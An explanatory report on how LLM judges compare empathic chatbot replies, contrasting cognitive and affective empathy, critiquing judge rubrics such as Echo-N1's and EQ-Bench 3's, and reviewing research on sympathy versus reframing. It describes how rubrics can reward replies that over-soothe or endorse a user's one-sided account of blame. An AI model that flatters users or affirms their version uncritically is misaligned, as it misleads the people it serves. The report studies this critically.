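# Cognitive and affective empathy in pairwise judging of AI replies, and the risk of over-soothing the user

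## What are cognitive and affective empathy, and how does an LLM judge compare two replies?

Psychologists usually distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone thinks and feels and why, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. The distinction is now useful for evaluating chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). Many people bring their troubles to these chatbots, and developers want to know which model answers them best. Paying people to compare thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called an LLM judge. The judge receives a distressed user's message with two candidate replies and picks the more empathic one. Developers use these picks to rank models and sometimes to train them.

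We need to define understanding and comfort before we can say whether an LLM judge can tell a reply that shows understanding of the user from one that only comforts them.

### Kinds of empathy

*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) describes three main components of empathy in current research. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding another person's thoughts or emotional states. Affective empathy is experiencing the other person's emotion, generally while still knowing whose emotion it is. Motivational empathy, also called "empathic concern" or "compassion", is concern for the other person that moves one to act. Someone who hears that a friend has failed an exam may work out that she dreads telling her parents (cognitive), feel that dread himself (affective) and want to help (motivational), or he may do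 only one of these.

The psychologist Mark Davis introduced an older and still influential division in his 1980 questionnaire, which treats empathy as a set of "separate but related constructs". Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* describes the questionnaire's four scales, each with seven items. Perspective taking is the tendency to adopt other people's point of view, and empathic concern is the tendency to feel sympathy for the unfortunate. Personal distress is one's own discomfort when someone else is suffering ("Being in a tense emotional situation scares me"), and fantasy is the tendency to imagine oneself into fictional situations. Perspective taking corresponds closely to cognitive empathy, and empathic concern to motivational empathy. Affective empathy has no exact counterpart. Personal distress is the closest, but a person can be scared by a friend's grief without sharing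 it.

In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) separates feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel. When a friend loses her job, we can be concerned for her without feeling what she feels. He also separates imagining how another person feels from imagining how you would feel in their place. Imagining yourself in their place can help when you have little information, but you can easily get so absorbed in your own reaction that you lose sight of theirs. Taking someone's perspective also doesn't have to be friendly. A negotiator may do it to beat an opponent, and other people may do it, decide they would have reacted more sensibly, and condemn the person.

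Researchers dispute all of this, and not only the terminology. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected 43 distinct definitions, some purely affective, some purely cognitive, and many a mixture. They would call understanding that has no emotional side "empathic understanding" rather than empathy. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued similarly in a reply to Batson that the fraudster Bernie Madoff understood what people wanted well enough to exploit them, yet nobody would call him empathic. Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, rejects dividing empathy into components. He thinks the word covers more than half a dozen separate psychological states that are related but aren't parts of one thing. An essay at the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reviews over 400 research articles published between 2001 and 2017 and calls the variation in definitions "dizzying".

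*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate an appropriate response to another person's emotional state. By that definition, a well-chosen practical suggestion could count as affective empathy, which most psychologists would not expect. Two judges that both score "affective empathy" may therefore be measuring different things, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing their results.

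### What a judge can see

A judge of written replies can assess only the text. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) call the empathy that text conveys "expressed empathy" and note that it may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. They worked with clinical psychologists to build EPITOME, a framework that grades three aspects of a reply as absent, weak or strong. Trained crowdworkers then applied it to 10,143 pairs of posts and responses from online support forums.

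The example replies all respond to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack. "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction, and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. For interpretation, "I understand how you feel" is weak and "This must be terrifying" is strong. Exploration means asking questions. "What happened?" is weak because it is generic, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", counts as no empathy.

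"I feel really sad for you" gets the same grade whether a sad person or a program with no feelings wrote it, which is unavoidable when the judge has only the text. The grade for "This must be terrifying" is more of a problem. EPITOME classes interpretation as cognitive, but this sentence names a feeling without suggesting why the person has it, so a model could earn the grade with stock phrases. A judge meant to detect fuller understanding has to look for the user's reasoning and situation in the reply, as well as the right emotion word.

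Some of what people experience as empathy doesn't come from the text of a reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply and only the label varied, yet participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when the label credited a human. The effect came mostly from replies that stressed emotional sharing and care. Anat Perry, who co-authored the studies, argues in Nautilus that chatbots can express cognitive and motivational empathy but cannot offer affective empathy, because it comes from real-life experience. Most of the 21 chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed largely agreed. They saw no resonating or caring in AI, but they valued its understanding and help. If that is typical, understanding is a large part of what a chatbot can offer, and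 a judge that can't recognise it will miss much of what users value in a reply.

### Four replies to one message

In this invented example, a user writes that their manager presented the user's report to the directors as her own, that two colleagues called the user oversensitive for minding, and that the user can't stop thinking about it.

A mirroring reply restates the emotion and offers comfort:

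> I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. It makes complete sense that you're upset. Your feelings are valid, and I'm here for you.

An endorsing reply takes the user's side against the manager:

> She stole your work, and your colleagues are making excuses for her. People like that get ahead by using others. You're right to be furious.

An understanding reply explains why the colleagues' remark hurts, and leaves the manager's conduct open:

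> You told them about something that happened to your work, and they responded by talking about your personality. So the report is still unsettled, and you also have to defend the fact that you mind. I wonder if that's why you keep thinking about it.

A next-step reply opens with the same words as the understanding reply and then goes on:

> You may not know yet how she introduced the report. You could ask her, "How did you describe my part in it to the directors?" You would learn more from her answer than from your colleagues' opinion of you.

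The mirroring reply is soothing, meaning that it comforts, validates feelings or lowers distress. It could be sent unchanged to someone who had lost a dog, which is a fair sign that it is warm but shallow. The endorsing reply is easy to mistake for understanding because it engages with the particulars, but it judges the manager after hearing only one side. A useful check is to suppose that the user was wrong and the manager had credited them on the opening slide. "She stole your work" would then be false, but the understanding reply would still be true, because the colleagues did answer a complaint about work with a remark about character.

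Reframing means offering another way to interpret the situation. The next-step reply does this a little by treating the manager's presentation as something to find out about. A blunter version would be "Perhaps she was just presenting on behalf of the team." This might be correct, but if the reply opened with it, it would probably sound to this user like what the colleagues said.

In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), describing the user's feelings as understandable counts towards a factor called Soothe. Agreeing with the user's account of causes, or with their view of other people, counts towards Endorse. Offering an alternative interpretation, or gently pushing back on the user's moral framing, counts towards Reframe. Across 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6, Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04) or Reframe (−0.10), so how comforting a reply is barely helps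 predict whether it takes sides. None of the framework's nine dimensions directly measures whether the reply understood this particular user's situation, so that needs a separate measure.

A sentence's category depends on what the user already believes as well as on its wording. The coding guide in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) lists "It wasn't your fault" as an example of reframing, which it is for someone who blames themselves. It would be just as soothing for the user in the example, but because that user already blames the manager, it would be closer to endorsement.

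Over-soothing is soothing that takes the place of what the user needs, such as being understood, informed, challenged or helped to act. Adding two kind sentences to the start of the understanding reply would do no harm. The mirroring reply might be right for someone who wanted only a kind word, but it is over-soothing when it is all that this user gets. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a companion chatbot, gives its judge a similar instruction. If a user is upset because someone has denied or ignored their experience, the judge should treat a reply as limited in empathy if it soothes only the upset (the "secondary emotions") and not the dismissal that caused it.

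Acknowledging a user's experience easily turns into agreeing with their version of it. A judge that stops favoring replies that mirror the user's feelings may therefore start favoring replies that endorse the user's account of what happened.

### How pairwise judging works

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, in which the judge assesses one reply alone, from pairwise judging, in which it chooses between two, and listwise judging, in which it assesses a whole list. This report is concerned with pairwise judging.

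To compare the mirroring reply with the understanding reply, a developer gives the judge a prompt containing the user's message, the two replies under the neutral labels A and B, and a rubric, the written criteria for judging them. The judge typically writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. In the Echo-N1 prompt, the judge first writes a short profile of the user and their preferences. It then analyses both replies against the rubric, scores each from 1 to 5, and ends with a line declaring A or B the better. Other protocols also allow a tie.

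Then the developer runs the comparison again with the replies in the opposite order, because LLM judges can have a position bias, a tendency to favour the reply in a particular slot. If the judge answers "A" both times, it has picked the slot rather than a reply, so the verdict doesn't show which reply is better.

How often a judge changes its verdict when the two replies are swapped depends heavily on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and found inconsistent judgments in 76% of cases for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44% for a small Qwen model and 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Those models are small and now old, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) still found that swapping the order reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of forced choices.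 The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever text came later, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral.

Newer judges are less sensitive to answer order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. Most of this evidence concerns summaries and general questions, so we can only guess how far it applies to emotional support. Judging each pair in both orders takes only one extra run, so there is little reason to skip it. If the verdicts differ, the developer can record a tie or discard the pair.

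However, swapping the order of the replies does not detect a preference for something in the reply itself. A judge that picks "I'm here for you" in either position passes the test.

### From verdicts to ratings

A developer with thousands of verdicts usually wants a single number for each model. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Write the strength of a model with rating $R$ as $10^{R/400}$, the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess, and the formula becomes

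$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A has a rating of 1100 and model B a rating of 1000, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. In practice, the developer starts with the results and works out the ratings from them. If A's replies won 64 comparisons out of 100, the developer infers a lead of about 100 points.

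The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all competitors sit on one scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that LLM judges can violate this assumption by having circular preferences. For example, a judge might prefer the mirroring reply to the endorsing one because it is calmer, the endorsing reply to the understanding one because it is more loyal, and the understanding reply to the mirroring one because it is more specific. No set of ratings can reproduce all three verdicts. The same paper points out that Elo updates ratings after each comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts at once avoids this.

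Even when the ratings fit well, a single verdict hides which quality decided it. "A is better" is the same output whether the judge responded to understanding, comfort, agreement or sheer length, and piling up more verdicts doesn't help. Suppose that what the judge responds to is quality plus some bonus for warm language. The lead that the developer measures is then

$$R_A - R_B = (q_A - q_B) + \beta\,(w_A - w_B)$$

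where $q$ is quality, $w$ is the warmth of the wording and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. The verdicts pin down only the left-hand side. If model A uses warmer language, a 100-point lead could be all quality with $\beta$ at zero, or all bonus with no difference in quality, and the two cases would produce identical win rates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about a judge's preferences in presentation generally: comparison data alone cannot separate them from quality, so any correction rests on an assumption that someone has to state and test. Its own tests on fifteen judges found a strong bias towards longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones, so a correction that suits one judge can be wrong for another. For a 100-point lead in "empathy", the missing information is whether the winning replies understood anyone, and that has to come from somewhere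 other than the win rate.

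## How do judge prompts tell understanding from soothing?

A developer can supply that information in the rubric by telling the judge to look for understanding and to distrust comfort that comes without it. But it is hard to word the rubric so that comfort alone can't earn marks for understanding.

Zhang and colleagues attempted it at length in the prompt for their "Empathetic Judger", the judge whose verdicts they used to train Echo-N1.

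### The Echo-N1 prompt

The prompt casts the judge as an "extremely demanding" expert who compares two replies by Aven, the chatbot's persona, and who never gives "indulgent" scores. Then come three principles, for cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy. ("Emotional" here means affective.)

Under the cognitive principle, a reply should recognise the user's emotion and also show an understanding of their "cognitive experience", which covers their viewpoints, stance, effort and the internal logic of their situation. The judge has to decide whether the user mainly needs emotional comfort or validation of that experience. When somebody has dismissed the user's experience, the reply must address the dismissal before it addresses how upset the user is.

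The user whose colleagues called them oversensitive fits this description. "Your feelings are valid, and I'm here for you" responds to the user's upset but not to the colleagues' dismissal, so a judge that follows the prompt should prefer the reply that shows understanding. A strength of the prompt is that it describes a specific way soothing fails and gives the judge a condition for recognising it.

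The emotional principle puts sincerity first. A reply can be warm, or it can use humour or exaggeration if that suits the user, as long as it doesn't use them to avoid the main issue. When the user is angry with Aven, the reply has to address the criticism and try to repair the relationship. If a user complains that Aven forgot their birthday, Aven should admit it before showing any affection.

The motivational principle is odder, because motivational empathy usually means wanting to help, but here the judge has to mark down "excessive guidance or overly rational responses", particularly when the user needs company. Under this principle, the reply should let emotions run their natural course and shouldn't push the user towards self-improvement. The goal is "emotional resonance and acceptance", which sounds much more like affective empathy. So the rubric rewards resonance under two of its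 three principles and has no principle that rewards practical help.

The judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the scale depends on whether the reply has the right "direction":

- 1: the wrong direction, in a way that may hurt the user or escalate a conflict.
- 2: the wrong direction without obvious harm, such as off-topic comfort or a change of subject.
- 3: the right direction, with identifiable flaws in wording, timing or depth.
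- 4: the right direction and well executed, but not deep enough to make the user feel completely understood.
- 5: no better reply is imaginable. The prompt calls this "almost impossible to achieve".

Comfort that misses the point can't score above 2, however gracefully the model phrases it. But the judge has to decide what the user wants before it can apply the scale. As the scale is written, the same practical suggestion scores at least 3 if the judge decides the user wants help, and at most 2 if it decides the user wants company.

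In the four-step workflow, the judge writes a user profile and a summary of preferences, each up to 100 words, before it gives the scores and the verdict. A language model produces text in order, so what it writes in the profile can influence the scores.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no universal standard exists for a good empathetic reply, because a reply that seems natural to a more expressive user may seem intrusive to an avoidant one. They also argue that human annotators would drift towards their own preferences. For the training data, the researchers therefore had a strong model infer what each user wanted, and the conversation's original annotator checked the result. Nobody checks the inference when the judge runs automatically on a new conversation.

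### Validation, agreement and advice

"Validation" can mean "I can see how you got there" or "you're right", and the prompt doesn't distinguish the two. The judge's choice between comfort and validation makes this worse, because some users need neither. They may have misread the situation or lack a fact that would change their mind.

The endorsing reply to the user with the report ("She stole your work, and your colleagues are making excuses for her") does well by the cognitive principle, because it acknowledges the user's stance and their work and directly answers the colleagues' dismissal. The definition of a score of 1 mentions escalating conflict, but only for replies that already violate an empathy principle, and it's hard to say which one this reply violates. The reply might even earn a 5, since the top score goes to a reply that creates a moment of "feeling truly understood", and the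 user can feel that way even if the reply is wrong about their manager.

The next-step reply has the opposite problem. It suggests asking the manager how she described the user's part in the report, which leaves open the possibility that she described it fairly. A judge could read that as one more person doubting the user's experience, or as steering the user.

The motivational principle has a sensible purpose. Many people who complain about their day don't want a plan, and a chatbot that answers every complaint with a list of advice is tiresome. The prompt also discourages only "excessive" guidance, so a careful judge could accept one well-chosen suggestion. But the suggestion would earn the reply little credit under any of the principles and might count against it. That small disadvantage can decide a pairwise comparison. If two replies show the same understanding and only one offers a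 suggestion, the rubric gives the judge more reason to pick the other.

### The student and the exam

Zhang and colleagues print one complete verdict from their trained judge. The user is about to sit a postgraduate entrance exam and writes that all the memorising is making them break down, ending with a crying emoticon. The judge's only other information is that the user is an INTJ, one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types.

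The first reply says the exam is tough and having to memorise so much must be overwhelming, then asks, "Are you still memorizing things right now?" The second says that just hearing about it brings on a headache, calls cramming in all that information "torture", and offers to find some instrumental music to clear the user's mind. The judge gives the first reply 3 and the second 5.

Its explanation under cognitive empathy is that the music reply identifies the source of the pain, memorising, while the question reply identifies only the result, feeling overwhelmed. This is false, because the question reply explicitly says that the memorising must be overwhelming. Both replies name the same cause, and they differ in that the music reply uses a stronger word for it, "torture" rather than "overwhelming". Neither adds anything about why this student finds memorising so hard.

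The judge uses "torture" again under affective empathy, where it credits the music reply with matching the user's intensity and calls "tough" too mild. That is a fair point about affective empathy, but the judge has now credited the same word under two headings, and under the first it counted emotional intensity as understanding.

The question reply still isn't good. Its question is flat, and a tired student could hear it as a hint to get back to work. The music reply at least offers a break, and many students might prefer it, so the verdict could be right even though the explanation is wrong. A score of 5 is harder to defend, because a 5 on this scale means that no better reply is imaginable.

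The profile doesn't help much either, since it only repeats the student's message and adds "INTJ". The judge then concludes that the student wants "emotional resonance and companionship, not a solution", which nothing in the message establishes. The T in INTJ stands for "thinking", so if anything, the label suggests someone who might welcome a more analytical reply. In its reasoning, the judge attributes its view of the student's needs to a "new strategy" that doesn't appear in the printed input. The input does label the two replies "Inquiry" and "Sympathy". If the judge saw those labels, they strongly hinted at which reply an empathy judge should choose.

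Neither reply deals with the studying. An invented reply that does might go:

> No wonder you're worn out. Is it the amount, or do you keep forgetting what you learned last week? If you keep forgetting, testing yourself in short bursts may be less miserable than rereading everything.

This reply is the best of the three by the cognitive principle, because it tries to find out how the problem works for this student. It would probably do badly by the motivational principle, because the judge marked down the question reply for pulling "the focus back to the task", and this reply spends most of its length on the task. The judge's reasoning suggests that it would lose to the music reply, but the comparison included no reply like this one, so we can't tell whether the judge would reward it.

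One example can't show how often the judge makes this mistake, and a model's written reasons aren't always what produced its verdict. But the team chose to print this example, and it shows that even when a prompt defines cognitive empathy carefully, a judge can still apply the definition to the strongest emotional word.

### Separate scores for feeling and understanding

One way to stop a judge from counting the same word twice is to ask about each kind of empathy in a separate prompt. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical diagnoses. Its 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, region, education and illness. For each prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each wrote a short speech in which a doctor gives the patient the diagnosis. Both models then judged all the speeches, scoring affective and cognitive empathy separately, each from 1 to 3.

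For affective empathy, a score of 1 means little or no emotional resonance, and a 2 means the speech acknowledges feelings but only partly shares or validates them. A 3 requires the speech to share "genuinely" in the person's emotional state and convey "warmth and understanding". A judge can't tell from text whether the sharing is genuine, and "understanding" belongs to cognitive empathy, not affective.

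The cognitive scale is better. A speech gets a 1 if it overlooks or misrepresents the person's perspective, or sticks to facts and generic advice. It gets a 2 if it engages with the experience but misses subtler cues, and a 3 if it reflects the person's situation with "insight and precision". By that wording, a reply that could be sent unchanged to someone else shouldn't get a 3.

Scoring the two kinds of empathy separately revealed differences that a single score would have obscured. Speeches to patients with a medical degree scored lower on affective empathy than speeches to patients with a high-school education or less, with averages ranging from about 2.3 to 2.8. Cognitive scores stayed between about 2.8 and 3.0 at every level of education. Affective scores varied more by illness, ranging from about 2.2 to 3.0 for Alzheimer's disease and from 1.6 to 2.3 for chronic heart disease, while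 cognitive scores were again near the top for both.

Yao and colleagues treat the education gap as a bias, and it could be one, since a doctor with cancer is as frightened as anyone else. But some doctors may prefer a plainer account of their own diagnosis. The affective scale can't distinguish a cold speech from a suitably restrained one, because expressing more feeling never lowers the score, even when a speech contains too much comfort.

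The steady cognitive scores are less reassuring than they look, because nearly all of them are close to 3 out of 3, which leaves the scale almost no room to show a difference. Another problem is that the patient never speaks. Yao and colleagues' prompts list the patient's characteristics and ask for a speech, so the judge rates insight into the perspective of someone who hasn't expressed one.

Yao and colleagues also tried a second set of criteria, from the EmotionQueen benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both models averaged only about 1.1 out of 3 for recognising implicit emotions, and about the same for recognising key events. They read this as a severe deficit in the models, but the prompts may have contained no emotion to detect. The models scored near the top of a three-point scale under one rubric and near the bottom under another, although both rubrics scored abilities that sound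 like understanding.

Scores also depended on the judge, with a correlation below 0.5 between GPT-4o's and Claude's. GPT-4o rated affective empathy about 0.3 points higher overall than Claude did and favoured its own speeches, while Claude marked its own down. These differences were small for cognitive empathy, but those scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary.

Four members of the research team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. GPT-4o scored these speeches significantly higher than the humans did for both kinds of empathy, while Claude's scores didn't differ significantly from the humans'. The humans also found less affective empathy in speeches to African women than in speeches to European women, a difference that didn't appear in either judge's scores. The human panel was small, and both judges are now old models, but a newer judge using the same affective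 rubric would still have no way to mark down too much comfort.

### More criteria, and rules for ranking them

Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench 3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, uses pairwise judging with more criteria. The models under test take part in role-plays about things like parenting, relationship conflict and tension at work, and a judge compares what two models did in the same scenario. On its leaderboard page, EQ-Bench lists eight criteria for the comparison:

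- how much empathy the model demonstrates
- how pragmatic it is, meaning whether it puts emotional intelligence to use
- how deep its insight goes
- its dexterity in social situations
- how well it reasons about emotions
- whether it validates or challenges the other person as the scene requires
- how well its message suits the recipient and the circumstances
- its emotional intelligence as a whole

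Two of these criteria fill gaps in the Echo-N1 prompt. The pragmatic criterion rewards useful help, and the criterion on validation and challenge allows a reply to win by disagreeing with the user. In this report's example, the next-step reply could score on both. But the second criterion doesn't specify when a challenge is appropriate, so a judge that favors validation could choose the validating reply every time and still follow the rubric.

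According to EQ-Bench's documentation, the judge awards a winning margin on each criterion. A developer can therefore see whether a model won on insight or on demonstrated empathy, which a single overall verdict would not show. The final ranking, however, combines all the margins into one number. The eight margins also aren't necessarily independent, because a reply's tone may lead the judge to favour it on empathy, dexterity and overall emotional intelligence together.

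In the role-plays, each model has to write down what it and the other people think and feel before it gives its final response. These notes can give the judge evidence of understanding that an ordinary chat reply doesn't contain. They can also mislead the judge, because a model could analyse a situation well in its notes and then send the person a stock phrase.

The benchmark cuts the outputs short before the pairwise comparison to reduce the judge's bias towards longer answers. That's reasonable, but it could put replies at a disadvantage if they begin with acknowledgement and put the useful part at the end, as the next-step reply does.

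EQ-Bench 3's leaderboard has a "Warm" column and a "Compliant" column, which covers willingness to follow instructions or agree with the user, but neither counts towards the Elo rating. The benchmark also has a separate scoring mode that does include warmth, in which the judge grades one model at a time. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports EQ-Bench 3 results on seven dimensions, one of them warmth. People can easily misread an "EQ-Bench 3" result because it may be either a ranking that excludes warmth or a set of scores that includes it.

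*PERM* (2026), which trains models for empathy, defines these dimensions. Depth of insight is the response's understanding of the underlying situation and "latent concerns", and warmth is the kindness, care and support in its tone. *PERM* groups demonstrated empathy with warmth, under style of expression, and depth of insight with emotional reasoning. That seems right, because a reply can display a lot of empathy while having little insight.

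Judges can disagree on scores even when the qualities they're scoring are clearly defined. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a trained model an overall score of 59.60, while GPT-5.5 gave the same model 37.65. The model's gains in insight and emotional reasoning were among the most consistent across the judges, while warmth was less stable. This is only one set of models, but it's mildly encouraging for measuring understanding, since warmth might have seemed easier to agree on.

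Another option is to tell the judge which features to prefer. For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), psychology experts wrote the comparison criteria and ranked certain features, such as open-ended questions over closed ones. The prompts include examples of excellent and poor responses, and the judge has to write its analysis before its verdict. Empathetic understanding and "emotion matching" are separate dimensions, so matching the user's intensity shouldn't count as understanding, as it did with the exam.

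Rules about form can also mislead a judge. EPITOME grades the closed question "Are you feeling alone right now?" above the open "What happened?" because it's more specific. A judge that only preferred open questions to closed ones would reverse that order. The rule makes sense in counselling, where closed questions tend to get short answers, but whether a question is open is weak evidence of whether the model understood the person.

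### Judging a whole conversation

Zhang and colleagues wrote a second prompt, for rating complete conversations, that is much stricter about empty comfort. It gives the judge the title "Chief Empathy Experience Officer" and warns against "flowery rhetoric". The main fault is "semantic echo", which means repeating what the user meant in fancier words without adding information. In the prompt's example, a user says they are tired and the chatbot answers, "Your soul longs for a pause."

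This is close to a definition of mirroring, and it would penalize much of what the pairwise prompt allows. The music reply to the student might lose marks because "torture" adds no information to "breaking down". It might also avoid the penalty, because its words are plain and the offer of music is at least something new.

The judge first has to ignore the chatbot's replies and work out what the user needs. This includes whether the user was venting, asking for advice or making small talk, and whether they were too exhausted to take much in. The judge also has to work out whether they most wanted silent company, concrete answers or to be treated as an equal. The pairwise prompt leaves out concrete answers, since it only offers a choice between comfort and validation. The judge also receives a detailed profile of the user's backstory, personality and core needs.

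It then awards up to 30 points for natural language, 40 for fitting the user's state and 30 for the depth and development of the conversation. A conversation gets credit for "highlight moments" only if they bring new information or a shift in perspective. The judge must also assess whether the chatbot stopped at comforting the user or led them towards self-acceptance or a different view. The pairwise prompt warns against steering the user towards an objective, so the same reframing could lose a pairwise comparison but earn points under the team's scoring prompt.

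The output format partly undermines this. The judge is supposed to diagnose the user before scoring, but it has to print the total score first and the diagnosis near the end. Unless the model reasons privately before it answers, it commits to a score before writing down what the user needed. The pairwise prompt has a better order, with the profile before the scores.

A judge scoring a whole conversation also has to consider who deserves credit for an insight. Zhang and colleagues tell the judge not to credit the chatbot when an articulate user did the work. *EmoTrace* (2026), a framework for generating psychological support dialogues, instead counts the seeker's contribution towards the score. Its rubric gives up to five points for empathy, with attention to premature positive reframing, judgement and over-guidance, and up to four more for the seeker's autonomy, which includes explaining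 their own feelings or behaviour and proposing new ways to see things.

*EmoTrace* scores a conversation higher when the seeker reaches a new perspective themselves. This protects people from a counsellor who offers interpretations too early, but a thoughtful seeker could also raise the score of a counsellor who did very little. The criterion can't be applied directly to a comparison of two single replies, because the judge has to choose before the user has answered either.

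| Prompt | Rewards | Penalises | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, pairwise | Acknowledging the user's views, stance and efforts; sincerity; emotional resonance | Soothing that ignores a dismissed experience; evasion; excessive guidance; "overly rational" replies | Clear credit for practical help; the difference between validating and agreeing |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole conversation | Plain language; fit with the user's state; new information or perspective | Semantic echo; forced metaphors; complex replies to an exhausted user | Whether the user's account is accurate |
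| Yao and colleagues, affective | Shared feeling, validation and warmth | Little emotional resonance | Any limit on comfort |
| Yao and colleagues, cognitive | Precise insight into the person's situation | Misread perspectives; bare facts; generic advice | Whether insight goes with agreement |
| EQ-Bench 3, pairwise | Empathy, insight, practical skill, tailoring, and validation or challenge as the scene requires | Doing worse than the other model on these criteria | A rule for when to challenge |

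None of these prompts explicitly penalizes a reply for accepting the user's version of who is to blame. EQ-Bench 3 comes closest, because the reply that endorses the user's version could lose for failing to challenge the user, but only if the judge decides the scene called for a challenge.

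## When does comforting a person fail to help them?

A rubric that penalizes empty comfort is based on the assumption that a reply can make someone feel supported without helping them. Psychologists have tested that assumption, first with friends doing the comforting and more recently with chatbots.

### Relief and recovery

The psychologist Bernard Rimé distinguishes two kinds of support for people who talk about their emotions. Socio-affective support offers comfort, sympathy and validation, while cognitive support helps the person reinterpret what happened. In his model, socio-affective support brings temporary relief, but cognitive support brings recovery, meaning that the event upsets the person less.

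Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, argue that three things keep a bad memory painful: a goal that the event blocked, a belief about the world that it contradicted, and the person's original interpretation of it. Someone who retells the event without changing any of these sets off the same emotion again. A sympathetic listener can calm them for a few hours, but then the distress and the wish to talk about it return. People easily mistake the temporary relief for recovery, which would explain the popular belief that venting helps people get over what happened.

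Cognitive support means trying to change how someone sees a situation, while cognitive empathy means understanding how they see it. A listener can fully understand a friend's view without trying to change it, or point out an upside without understanding that view at all.

Nils and Rimé tested the model with 89 psychology students, each of whom brought a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and the Nazi concentration camps, then talked with the student for five to ten minutes. Some students had written instructions to be sympathetic, and others to be emotionally neutral. About half of each group also had to offer a positive perspective on the film, and the rest had to keep their opinions to themselves. The positive perspective was that the footage had helped to toughen laws on sex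 tourism and close the markets, and that human beings also develop vaccines and fight poverty.

Straight after the conversation, guests rated from 1 to 10 how much the film had upset them. The average was 6.2 with reframing and 7.1 without it. Sympathy had the opposite effect, with guests averaging 7.0 when the listener was sympathetic and 6.2 when the listener was neutral. Two days later, 81 of the guests came back and watched the film again. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much the conversation had benefited them.

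| What the listener offered | Upset by the film after two days (1–10) | Perceived benefit of the conversation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and reframing | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Sympathy only | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Guests who had received only sympathy were about as upset as guests whose friend had been deliberately detached, yet they rated the conversation higher. This is the important result for anyone who evaluates support by asking people whether it helped, but it is also one of the weaker ones, because the effect of sympathy on perceived benefit was only marginally significant. Reframing had a clearer effect on how upset people were after two days (p < 0.01).

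Right after the conversation, guests with a sympathetic listener did feel closer to that person and less lonely, but neither difference was significant two days later.

Nils and Rimé's experiment can't support their conclusion that putting an emotion into words made it worse, because everyone talked and only the listener's behaviour varied. They summarise a 2004 experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues that included a group who didn't talk. People whose listener challenged their view recovered better than the silent group, but people whose listener validated them did not.

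The comfort and reframing conditions also overlapped. The reframing script told students to insist that the guest's feelings were "completely normal and legitimate", so even the neutral reframers offered some validation. The sympathetic students had to express "comprehension", so the study doesn't separate understanding from comfort. The film was about strangers, and it's probably easier to accept a new perspective on a documentary than on your own divorce, especially when the listener has a list of encouraging facts ready.

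### Co-rumination

In Rimé's model, comfort at worst has no long-term effect. But some supportive conversations may add to the distress. The psychologist Amanda Rose described this in 2002 as co-rumination, which *Problem Talk in Adolescence* defines as "excessively discussing personal problems" with one other person. The two go over the problem repeatedly, speculate about it, encourage each other to keep talking, and dwell on how bad it feels.

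*The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of a girl who finds out she wasn't invited to a party. Suppose she tells a friend, who sympathises and asks what happened. They reread the messages and guess at motives, and each guess keeps her attention on the slight and gives her something new to be upset about. According to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, bad feeling rises during such talk, particularly if neither friend tries to move on to a distraction or a solution. The conversation also makes the two feel closer, which gives them a reason to repeat it.

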